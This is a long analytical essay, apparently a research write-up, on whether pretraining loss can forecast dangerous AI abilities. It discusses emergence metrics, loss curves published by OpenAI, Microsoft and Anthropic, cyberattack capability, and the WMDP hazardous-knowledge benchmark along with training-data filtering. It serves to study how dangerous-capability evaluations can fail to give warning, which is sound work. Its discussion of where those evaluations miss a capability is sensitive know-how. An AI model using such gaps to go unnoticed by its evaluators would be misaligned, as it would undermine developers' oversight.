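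"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abilities seem to appear abruptly because of how they are scored, using arithmetic problems and four models from the GPT-3 family. The models seemed to acquire four-digit addition abruptly when scored on whether the entire answer was correct, but they improved smoothly when scored on how many digits someone would have to change to correct it. A larger set of test problems showed that even the small models answered correctly more often than chance, though too rarely for a short test to detect.

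In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored one family of models with a continuous measure, the jumps they had picked out disappeared.

However, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for a dangerous task. In the 50-step example, the average number of correct steps rises by 8% between the two models, from 45 to 48.5, while the chance of completing the task rises 42-fold. If the task is a cyberattack that fails at the first error, the network's defenders care about the chance of completion. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task,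 not only about the mathematical form of the metric.

The argument is more useful as advice on how to get a warning. Evaluators who score partial progress can see a model getting closer to completing a task that it still almost always fails. Larger tests also help, because a model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing all of 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of failing all of 1,000.

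The choice of metric also probably doesn't explain every jump. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to tasks that still show discontinuities when the metric is changed, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

Du and colleagues tested the claim by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, which also stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2.

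The other was the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, which did improve before the threshold. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the subject. A model that always chose option A with complete confidence would be right a quarter of the time on four-option questions and have an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learned to give each option a probability of 0.25, its score would improve to 0.75, although it still wouldn't know any of the answers. Du and colleagues found that models did no better than 0.75 until they crossed the threshold. A smooth metric can therefore improve steadily before the ability of interest does.

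### Where prediction is lost between loss and score

Even when a test score doesn't jump, it can be much harder to predict than a loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the problem through the calculation of a multiple-choice score. Using five families of models and twelve benchmarks, they checked how closely a model's result on each question followed its training compute.

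The calculation starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this rose reliably with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step divides the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the options. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The last step, which marks the model right only if the correct option has the highest probability, weakened the relation further.

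The score is hard to forecast because a researcher has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the right one. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong one 0.08, and its successor gives them 0.20 and 0.25, the successor's loss on the right answer is 0.69 nats lower, yet it gets the question wrong. A continuous metric does not solve this. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, and it was little or no more predictable than the relative probability of the right one.

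A model that acts on its most probable output will take the right action only if that action is more probable than every wrong one. This applies to dangerous tasks too, though few of them are multiple-choice. The probability of the right move in an attack could rise a lot while the model still usually chooses another. Post-training could then make the right move the most probable, so the ability might appear with no further fall in loss.

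This analysis also started from the loss on each question, which is much closer to the test than the average loss over a broad text. Predicting from average loss requires first estimating the loss on the task, and the relationship between the two depends largely on the training text.

### Different training text, different curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied this step with more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They plotted the loss on general text against the loss on the correct answers to nine common tests. The points for each type of model followed a curve of the form

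L_task ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where the two E terms are the lowest losses reachable with the given training data, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. The researchers then changed one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the tokenizer or the training text, and retrained the models to see whether the new points stayed on the old curve.

Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect on the curve, and replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, barely moved it. Changing the tokenizer usually made little difference, although one group of published models deviated for reasons the researchers could not determine. But changing the training text shifted the curve substantially, and just removing duplicate documents shifted it slightly.

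In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) adopt the working assumption that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, provided that the training data stay the same. They call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and use it to compare model designs. The correspondence helps a developer who wants to use loss to track a series of models trained on one fixed dataset.

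The curve does not predict test scores, though. On ARC-Challenge, one of the Mamba models never beat random guessing, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the curve. The curve would not have shown when the model would start answering correctly.

Some changes to training data seem to leave the relationship between loss and ability intact. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of expanding a limited supply of training data and found that, for models of all sizes, average accuracy on five tests, mostly of reading and common sense, followed one curve against loss in bits per byte. However, averaging can hide differences on individual tests.

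Changes in the subject matter of the training data are more serious. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a model trained only on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages. Its general question answering improved with scale as usual, but its scores on code and mathematics fell back towards chance. A loss threshold for cyberattack ability based on such a model would be useless for a model trained on a lot of code.

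The choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined models trained on two different datasets, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when they measured it on text in 100 programming languages. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons. OpenAI's published losses also come from computer code, so comparisons with models trained on a different share of code might be distorted in the same way.

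Lourie, Hu and Cho also sorted 46 tests by how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 (39%) showed improvement smooth enough for a simple formula to fit. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear pattern. Researchers therefore cannot assume a smooth relation for a new task without checking. Loss could still be informative without one, since a test where scores jump could have a stable threshold.

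A relation between loss and ability that holds in one laboratory does not always hold in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tests that two research groups had both used, and three gave different trends. On one of the three, a test of common sense, scores rose steadily in one group's models but went up and down in the other's. The groups had used different architectures and question formats, and one had offered fewer answer choices. On one of the other tests, the groups only appeared to disagree, because one group's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show a trend.

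### Equal loss, different abilities

Even when the training data is fixed, loss may not predict specific abilities. Liu, Xie and colleagues trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text (*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, 2022). They had generated the text from known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly and train the models until their loss was close to it.

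Among models with nearly the same loss, larger ones learned new tasks better than smaller ones, and a model that kept training after its loss had levelled off continued to improve at learning them. The researchers could also make a model worse at the new tasks, without changing its loss, by adding a training objective designed to do so. Performance was correlated with the flatness of the solution, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly.

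Du and colleagues respond that language models are still far from their minimum loss and that they prompted models without further training. Both points limit what the artificial experiments imply about current models. However, dangerous abilities usually appear after post-training, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues tested. The differences they found were also largest near the minimum loss, so the problem may grow as developers reduce loss further.

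Chance can also affect whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, repeating the training with hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that had learned to handle longer numbers and one of networks that had not. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

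A developer who trains one model at each size would see either a smooth improvement or a sudden breakthrough, depending on luck. Some runs also succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did. A warning based on typical runs would therefore come too late for a run that gains a dangerous ability early.

To check whether their scoring rule had created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The clusters remained. They also took Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, reset the last layers to random values and continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. Some of the 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model learned to answer the questions in the required format, and others did not. All the copies of a model three times larger learned it. Much of this difference was in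 learning the answer format, which is less interesting than the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

Ordinary pretraining produces similar variation. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies ten versions of Pythia, each trained with a different seed, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned it, but at different points in training, and some of the smaller models never did.

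The learning was abrupt because it depended on attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into a copy of the model saved just before it, most of the ability appeared at once. But they plotted abilities against training steps, so their results do not directly show how much the loss varied at the point where abilities emerged.

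*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) compared emergence with loss in 30 tiny transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The networks learned an artificial language full of repeated passages, and each gained the ability to copy from an earlier passage between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe then looked for the loss threshold that, in hindsight, would have best predicted emergence. The networks crossed that threshold in almost the same order as they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

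But the loss threshold gave a median warning of only 50 steps, less than 1% of the training run, and in at least one network the ability appeared before the warning. A sign inside the network gave 975 steps of warning. The loss was probably falling because the network was already learning to copy, which helps a great deal in a repetitive language. Learning a skill that is rarely used in a broad text would not lower the loss as visibly, so even this short warning might disappear.

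### Moving a threshold between developers, and finding it in time

One developer's threshold applies to another's model only if the two models were trained on very similar text and the developers measure loss on the same held-out text in the same units. They must also use the same test and the same pass mark. In the 50-step task, a developer who requires 1% success would place the threshold at a loss per step of 0.092, while one who requires 50% would place it at 0.014.

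Post-training is harder to standardise, because methods improve every year. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether later models beat the best scores that earlier post-trained models had reached with the same compute. On four of six tests they largely did not, but on hard mathematics the best scores for the same compute kept rising. The study used compute instead of loss, but a loss threshold for mathematical reasoning would probably drift for the same reason. Multi-step cyberattacks depend on similar skills, so a threshold for them may also become outdated.

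Even under identical conditions, an ability may become steadily more likely as loss falls through a range, instead of appearing at a single threshold. If 30% of training runs gained a dangerous ability by a certain loss, there would be a 34% chance that the first three models to reach that loss all lacked the ability. Other developers might then conclude that this loss was safe.

Finding the threshold before any model has crossed it is harder still. When scores stay at chance and then rise, developers cannot tell from the flat part of the curve where the rise will begin. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that there is no guarantee of further tipping points at lower losses. The perplexity-capability correspondence, under which two models with equal loss will have the same abilities, does not help either, because it does not specify those abilities. Later developers can use a threshold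 found in one model as a warning, but the first developer to reach it cannot.

Trial runs with small models can fill part of this gap. Since model size mattered so little in Du and colleagues' experiments, a developer could train a small model for a long time, find the loss at which an ability appears, and expect a larger model to gain it at the same loss. But a small model cannot reach the losses of a frontier model, however long it trains. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could not get below a loss of about 2.13 even with unlimited data, while the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier reaches 1.97. Abilities that first appear between those two losses would not show up in the small model.

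Evaluators have a better chance of predicting an ability when they can break the task into steps and score each one. Suppose success per step has risen from 0.90 to 0.95 over two generations of models. Evaluators can calculate that a model needs about 0.986 per step to complete a 50-step task half the time, and can estimate when a model will reach that rate while complete successes are still rare. But they have to know what the steps are, and the forecast uses measurements of those steps, not the aggregate loss.

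## What do the loss curves published by OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic show?

Most of those experiments used small models and harmless tests. The public knew almost nothing about the losses of large commercial models until November and December 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each published some figures. Anthropic also presented its figures alongside a score for general capability, so readers can see how far loss and ability can diverge.

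### OpenAI's scale and Microsoft's place on it

In the post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. It measured them on a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In the same post, Pachocki linked certain losses to certain abilities.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability |
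|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Recent models | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model Pachocki does not name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Unknown |

Pachocki matched all but the last of these losses to abilities after the fact. The forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't include a specific ability, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it.

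The list also omits a long period in which loss hardly changed. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, and GPT-4o had 0.904 in May 2024. thezvi sees little difference in pretraining even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared during those years. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 could already reason step by step, and this led OpenAI to develop ways to bring out that ability.

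If that is right, models first had abilities that post-training could build on at a loss of 0.91, about 18 months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. A warning that early would be very useful. But the idea is hard to test, because slow elicitation could explain any ability that appears late.

The flat period ended in early 2026. On Cotra and Denain's fit, loss has since fallen about seven times as fast, so any forecast based on the earlier trend would have been badly wrong. GPT-4.5 had reached 0.876 in February 2025. At the old pace of 0.022 a year, loss would have reached 0.76 in about 2030, but OpenAI had a model at that level in 2026. Going from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window would take roughly three years at the old pace and five or six months at the new one.

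Neither pace is a reliable guide to the next year. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the most likely explanation for OpenAI's acceleration is a delayed catch-up: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a stock of unused compute at roughly the same time. OpenAI also attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI automating the work. Gains from a catch-up would eventually run out, whereas gains from automation might not.

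Microsoft published a single figure. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's held-out code and got a log-perplexity of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by thezvi, says this is in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unusually, the two companies' figures are directly comparable, because both use the same tokenizer.

MAI-2 Base's loss is therefore 0.019 above the level at which Pachocki places the new cyber abilities. That gap would give about six weeks' warning at OpenAI's 2026 pace, or about ten months' at the earlier pace. However, the threshold comes from OpenAI's models and post-training, and may not hold for Microsoft's. Comparing MAI-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same attack tasks, after post-training, would show whether a shared threshold is plausible.

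### How a capability index is fitted

Comparing loss with ability requires a measure of ability that works across several generations of models. A capability index provides one by combining many tests of different difficulty. A single test isn't enough, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and applies it to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

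Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Expected scores follow an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A program then searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. For example, the following scores fit two benchmarks with a slope of 1.

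| | Easier test (D = 1) | Harder test (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with C = 2 | 73% | 27% |
| Model with C = 3 | 88% | 50% |

Models can be ranked even if they took different tests. A model that took only the harder test and scored 50% gets a capability of 3, which places it above a model that took only the easier test and scored 73%.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the scale's zero point and unit size are conventions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the intervals, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same gain in ability as one from 140 to 150.

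Like an average loss, an index hides uneven abilities. A model that scored 50% on both tests above would get a capability of 2, the same as a model that scored 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. If the harder test measured skill at cyberattacks, the index would not show that the first model was nearly twice as good at them as the second.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, adds internal benchmarks to public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI. Neither index is very precise. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a public ECI of 154.0, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4.

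### Seven models on both measures

In Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, Kaplan compared AECI scores with pretraining losses. IT之家's news report on the reply and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) give the same figures.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
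| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 140 |

The Claude and OpenAI losses are on different scales because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. Faisal reports that only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

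GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the capability index. Anthropic estimated that its models gained about 15.5 points a year until late 2025, so 22 points is nearly a year and a half of progress at that rate. Imprecision in the index can't explain a gap that large, though it might explain the three points between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet. It probably doesn't explain the ten points between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

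GPT-4.5 is a problem for warnings based on loss. It was larger than GPT-4o and predicted text better than o3, but it scored 12 points lower than o3 on the AECI. If a dangerous ability required an AECI of 145, an alarm set at a loss of 0.89 would go off for GPT-4.5, which would lack the ability, but not for o3, which would have it.

### How post-training raises ability and leaves loss alone

Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful behaviour more frequent. Suppose a base model solves a programming problem in 1 attempt out of 10, which is odds of 1 to 9. If training multiplies those odds by 50, the new model succeeds about 85% of the time. The published loss stays the same, because it was measured on the base model.

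Measuring the finished model's loss instead would not solve the problem. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, and these can differ a good deal from what people write. A model's loss on ordinary code might even rise while it gets better at programming.

Longer reasoning raises ability in a different way. Suppose that finding a flaw in a program takes four inferences, and that a model gets each one right 90% of the time if it can write them down in turn. It will then find the flaw in about 66% of attempts, although it might almost never identify it without writing out those steps. The model can't write out steps in a loss test, because it must give a probability for the next token immediately.

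Low loss and long reasoning can partly substitute for each other. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it in the chain of thought. A lower-loss model may then solve in one step a problem that an older model could solve only by writing out its reasoning.

The base model still limits what post-training can achieve, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly argues that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness (the software and tools around the model) lets the model apply it. Raschka is nevertheless struck by how well loss still correlates with perceived performance in practice.

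Public evidence suggests that post-training had a large effect from 2024 onwards. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss did not start falling faster until 2026, so for nearly two years capability grew faster while loss kept falling at the same rate as before.

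One cannot say how much of this was due to reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that, within the same few months, developers also began to spend more compute on each answer and to let models write out their reasoning. It found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which is based on WeirdML V2, a test where models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks. Post-training may therefore mainly improve the skills developers choose to train, and neither loss nor a broad index would show which skills those are.

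The essay on the missing "good y-axis" notes that a shared measurement artefact could have produced the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's measure of task length, because benchmark designers choose tests with existing models in mind.

### A lower bound but no upper bound

Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. On this view, a model that predicts text very well will be fairly capable, but one that predicts it less well may be capable too if its developers are good at post-training.

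Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives some support to the lower bound. Neither is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower and scored 10 points higher. If the lower loss explained the whole gain, each 0.01 reduction in loss would add about 3.6 points. The 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would then explain less than one of the 22 points between their scores. Even this probably overstates the effect of loss, since GPT-4.5 also benefited from nine more months of progress in post-training.

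The lower bound is a tendency, and it assumes that the developer post-trains the model competently and that the model learned from a broad range of text. A model trained mostly on code might do very well on OpenAI's test set and still be poor at medicine or law. The bound also applies to average performance across many benchmarks, not to any one skill.

An upper bound on what a model can do at a given loss would be more useful for safety. If every model with a loss above 0.80 were incapable of a serious cyberattack, developers could skip the most expensive tests until a model's loss got close to that figure. Kaplan's comparisons don't establish such a threshold, so a high loss is poor evidence that a model is safe, even though a low loss is decent evidence that it is generally capable.

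A developer could estimate a temporary upper bound from the best score anyone has reached at a given loss, but would have to revise it constantly. In Kaplan's comparison, the best AECI at a loss of about 0.90 rose from 127 to 149 in 11 months. A developer who had taken 127 as the limit in May 2024 would have been wrong by the end of that year.

Loss has an advantage over training compute, the other number people commonly use to describe a base model. Better algorithms can lower a model's loss without more compute, and a compute figure alone would not show that progress. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many with much less. Faisal adds that outsiders had assumed far higher figures.

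### Few models and one kind of text

Kaplan's comparisons are striking, but they involve only seven models, which Kaplan presumably picked to make a point. Four are from OpenAI, and their losses span only 0.028. Over such a narrow range, loss can easily seem only weakly related to capability. Across OpenAI's whole series, where losses range from 0.99 down to 0.76, the models with the lowest losses are much more capable than those with the highest.

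But the overall trend is weak evidence too, because release dates follow the same trend. In five of the six possible pairs among the four OpenAI models, the newer model is the more capable one. The exception is o1 and GPT-4.5. The model with the lower loss is more capable in three pairs and less capable in two, and GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss. Release date therefore predicted capability better than loss did, though four models are too few to show much about loss in general.

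Forecasting research also treats release date as a serious alternative to loss. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) use it, along with compute and measures of general ability, to predict how well AI agents will do on benchmarks. A loss-based warning should be more accurate than that kind of forecast before anyone relies on it.

Another weakness is that the test set consists of one company's code, and developers can lower loss on code by training on more code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that may bring future gains. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, some of the steep fall in loss would reflect the change in training data rather than a general improvement. This is less of a problem for cyberattack than for most dangers, because a model that understands code better has learned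 something relevant to it.

The set is also small, as OpenAI admits. Since every model is tested on the same text, much of the random error cancels in a comparison, but some remains. If two models' penalties typically differ by 1 nat on a given token, the difference between their average losses has a standard error of about 0.003 on 100,000 independent tokens. The actual error would be larger, because tokens from the same file are not independent. The gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 could easily be noise, which strengthens Kaplan's point that their losses are the same. The fall from 0.876 to 0.76 is too large to be noise of that size.

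thezvi also reports two doubts about measurement. The first is that OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the chart for it. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.859 per old token, and its improvement on GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. Part of the flat period might thus be an illusion. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 is probably unaffected, since all of them came after the switch.

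A second doubt, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, is that the shape of the whole curve may be a measurement artefact. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible. Publishing the same models' losses on several other bodies of text, in bits per byte, would do much to settle the question.

### Cyberattack as a test case

Skill at cyberattack is the only dangerous capability that Pachocki ties to a particular loss, 0.80. Some of that skill clearly appeared before losses fell that low. The AI agent reached the top 5% in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, when OpenAI's best base model was GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876. If the agent ran on a model with comparable pretraining, strong competition skills appeared well above 0.80, and Pachocki observed a higher level of the same ability below it.

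The best-known jump came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but kept from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

The general index rose at the same time. On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 has an AECI of about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later, a gain that had previously taken around six months. The size of the speed-up depends on where the trend is split. Anthropic's models improved 1.86 times as fast afterwards if the split is at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it is at Opus 4.6.

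The size of the jump is also uncertain because an index is least reliable for the most capable model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method as Anthropic applied it, notes that most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, that the choice of benchmarks affects the score, and that few models and tests link the internal data to the public data.

It is less clear whether the loss fell as sharply. Anthropic's loss curve includes Mythos Preview, according to Faisal, and Kaplan's charts show loss falling over time at both companies. But neither Faisal nor IT之家 gives a loss for Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6, and a decline over the years doesn't show whether loss dropped unusually far between those two models.

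The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed at the time that the gains came largely from bigger or better pretraining, and that Mythos Preview used about 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than a tenth of that, although Mythos Preview may be an exception. Anthropic attributes the gains to advances by its human researchers and has kept the details private.

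Anthropic's statement that it did not train the model for cyberattack also doesn't show which stage of training produced the skill. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily to improve coding, and a model that learns to fix bugs also practises the trial and error that attacks require. The skill could therefore be an unplanned result of post-training, which the loss would not have shown. It could equally have come from better pretraining, or from both.

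OpenAI's data fit the pretraining explanation somewhat better. Its loss began to fall quickly in February 2026, and Pachocki says the cyber abilities appeared at losses that OpenAI reached only after that. But OpenAI's post-training was improving in the same months, so the order of events cannot separate the two causes.

Two pairs of models could help separate the effect of lower loss from the passage of time. One pair is Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later and whose AECI was back on the old trend. If Mythos Preview has both a much lower loss and much greater attack skill than Opus 4.7, a nine-day gap cannot explain the differences.

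The other pair is GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which have similar losses, according to thezvi, although GPT-5.5 came out in 2026. OpenAI could give the older base model the same post-training as the newer one and test both on the same attack tasks in a closed environment. If they did about equally well, loss would be a good guide to the skill that post-training can bring out. If GPT-5.5 did far better, pretraining would have changed something that matters for cyberattack without that change appearing in the loss.

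## Does hazardous technical knowledge follow general loss?

Hazardous technical knowledge should be easier to predict from loss than cyberattack capability, because much of this knowledge is written down and models learn most of their facts in pretraining. Among ordinary models, the more capable ones do know more about hazardous subjects. But researchers can also change how much a model knows about a hazardous subject, for example by removing it from the training text, while barely changing the model's results on general measures.

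### Testing for dangerous knowledge with proxy questions

A public test of hazardous knowledge can't contain the knowledge itself, so the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cover topics that lead up to it, lie close to it or form one part of it. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The version in use today seems to be smaller, since *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget, lists 3,668 questions.

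Li and colleagues treat a low score as more informative than a high one. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

WMDP is flawed even as a test of knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They built two stricter versions. One removes the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions in a cloze format, which compares how probable the model finds each answer without showing it the list of options.

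### Hazardous knowledge and general capability across models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known measurement of the link. It combines results from 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, and compares that score with accuracy on WMDP. The rank correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (The published figures are negative because the study counts a low WMDP score as safer.) Correlations with training compute were about as high, at 0.911, 0.830 and 0.857.

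The capability score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks, so a typical benchmark's correlation with the score is about 0.84. WMDP therefore tracks general capability roughly as closely as the benchmarks that define it. Some of WMDP's correlation may come from shared subject matter, since the 12 include a medical licensing exam and MMLU, which has a virology section.

A correlation of 0.875 leaves many exceptions. If the scores follow a roughly normal distribution, the more capable of two randomly chosen models would know less about hazardous biology about 15% of the time. The models ranged from half a billion to more than a hundred billion parameters, and almost any test of knowledge would separate the largest from the smallest. Exceptions should be more common between two frontier models of similar ability.

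In a more recent check, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (*FUSE*, 2026) gave 3,773 biology and chemistry questions to 12 commercial models released over 41 months. Only 304 of the questions were about specifically hazardous topics, and the rest covered the science behind them. Ranking the models on the 304 hazardous-topic questions gave nearly the same order as ranking them on the whole set, with a correlation of 0.93. Newer Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models generally knew more than older ones.

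The ranking was least stable at the top. GPT-5.5 led on the full set, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro led on the hazardous questions by 1.3 points, with a standard error of 2.6, and Kimi-K3 fell from second place to fourth. Eight models did better in biology than in chemistry, and four did the reverse. Since 265 of the 304 hazardous questions were about chemistry, the result shows little about hazardous biology. Jin and colleagues also counted an empty reply as a wrong answer, so their scores would not distinguish a refusal to answer from a lack of knowledge.

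Neither study measured loss, but loss falls as training compute rises, and Ren and colleagues found a close link between compute and hazardous knowledge. Hazardous knowledge is therefore probably closely linked to loss too. Post-training should also affect this link less for knowledge than for reasoning, because base models already came close to the best scores on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge.

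### Removing a subject from the training text

Researchers have tested whether hazardous knowledge must come with general capability by training pairs of models that differ only in whether they saw text on the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. For another model, they used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage of training, which uses higher-quality text, and restored those it judged harmless.

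| | No filter | Strong filter | Strong filter, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, final stage | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
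| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The strong filter reduced the cloze score to chance. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models kept half or slightly more of the original margin over chance, possibly because listed options make it easier to guess well.

Scores on general benchmarks hardly fell. LAMBADA is the most relevant because its task, predicting the last word of a passage, is the closest to measuring loss. The LAMBADA score didn't change under the strong filter and was seven points higher in the model that also used the classifier. Removing some biology text is unlikely to have caused such a gain, which probably reflects chance variation between training runs. If so, that variation could also have hidden a small decline in general ability.

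On a test set that included web pages, the filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A more precise filter could remove far less text, and the change would then be even less likely to show up in general measures.

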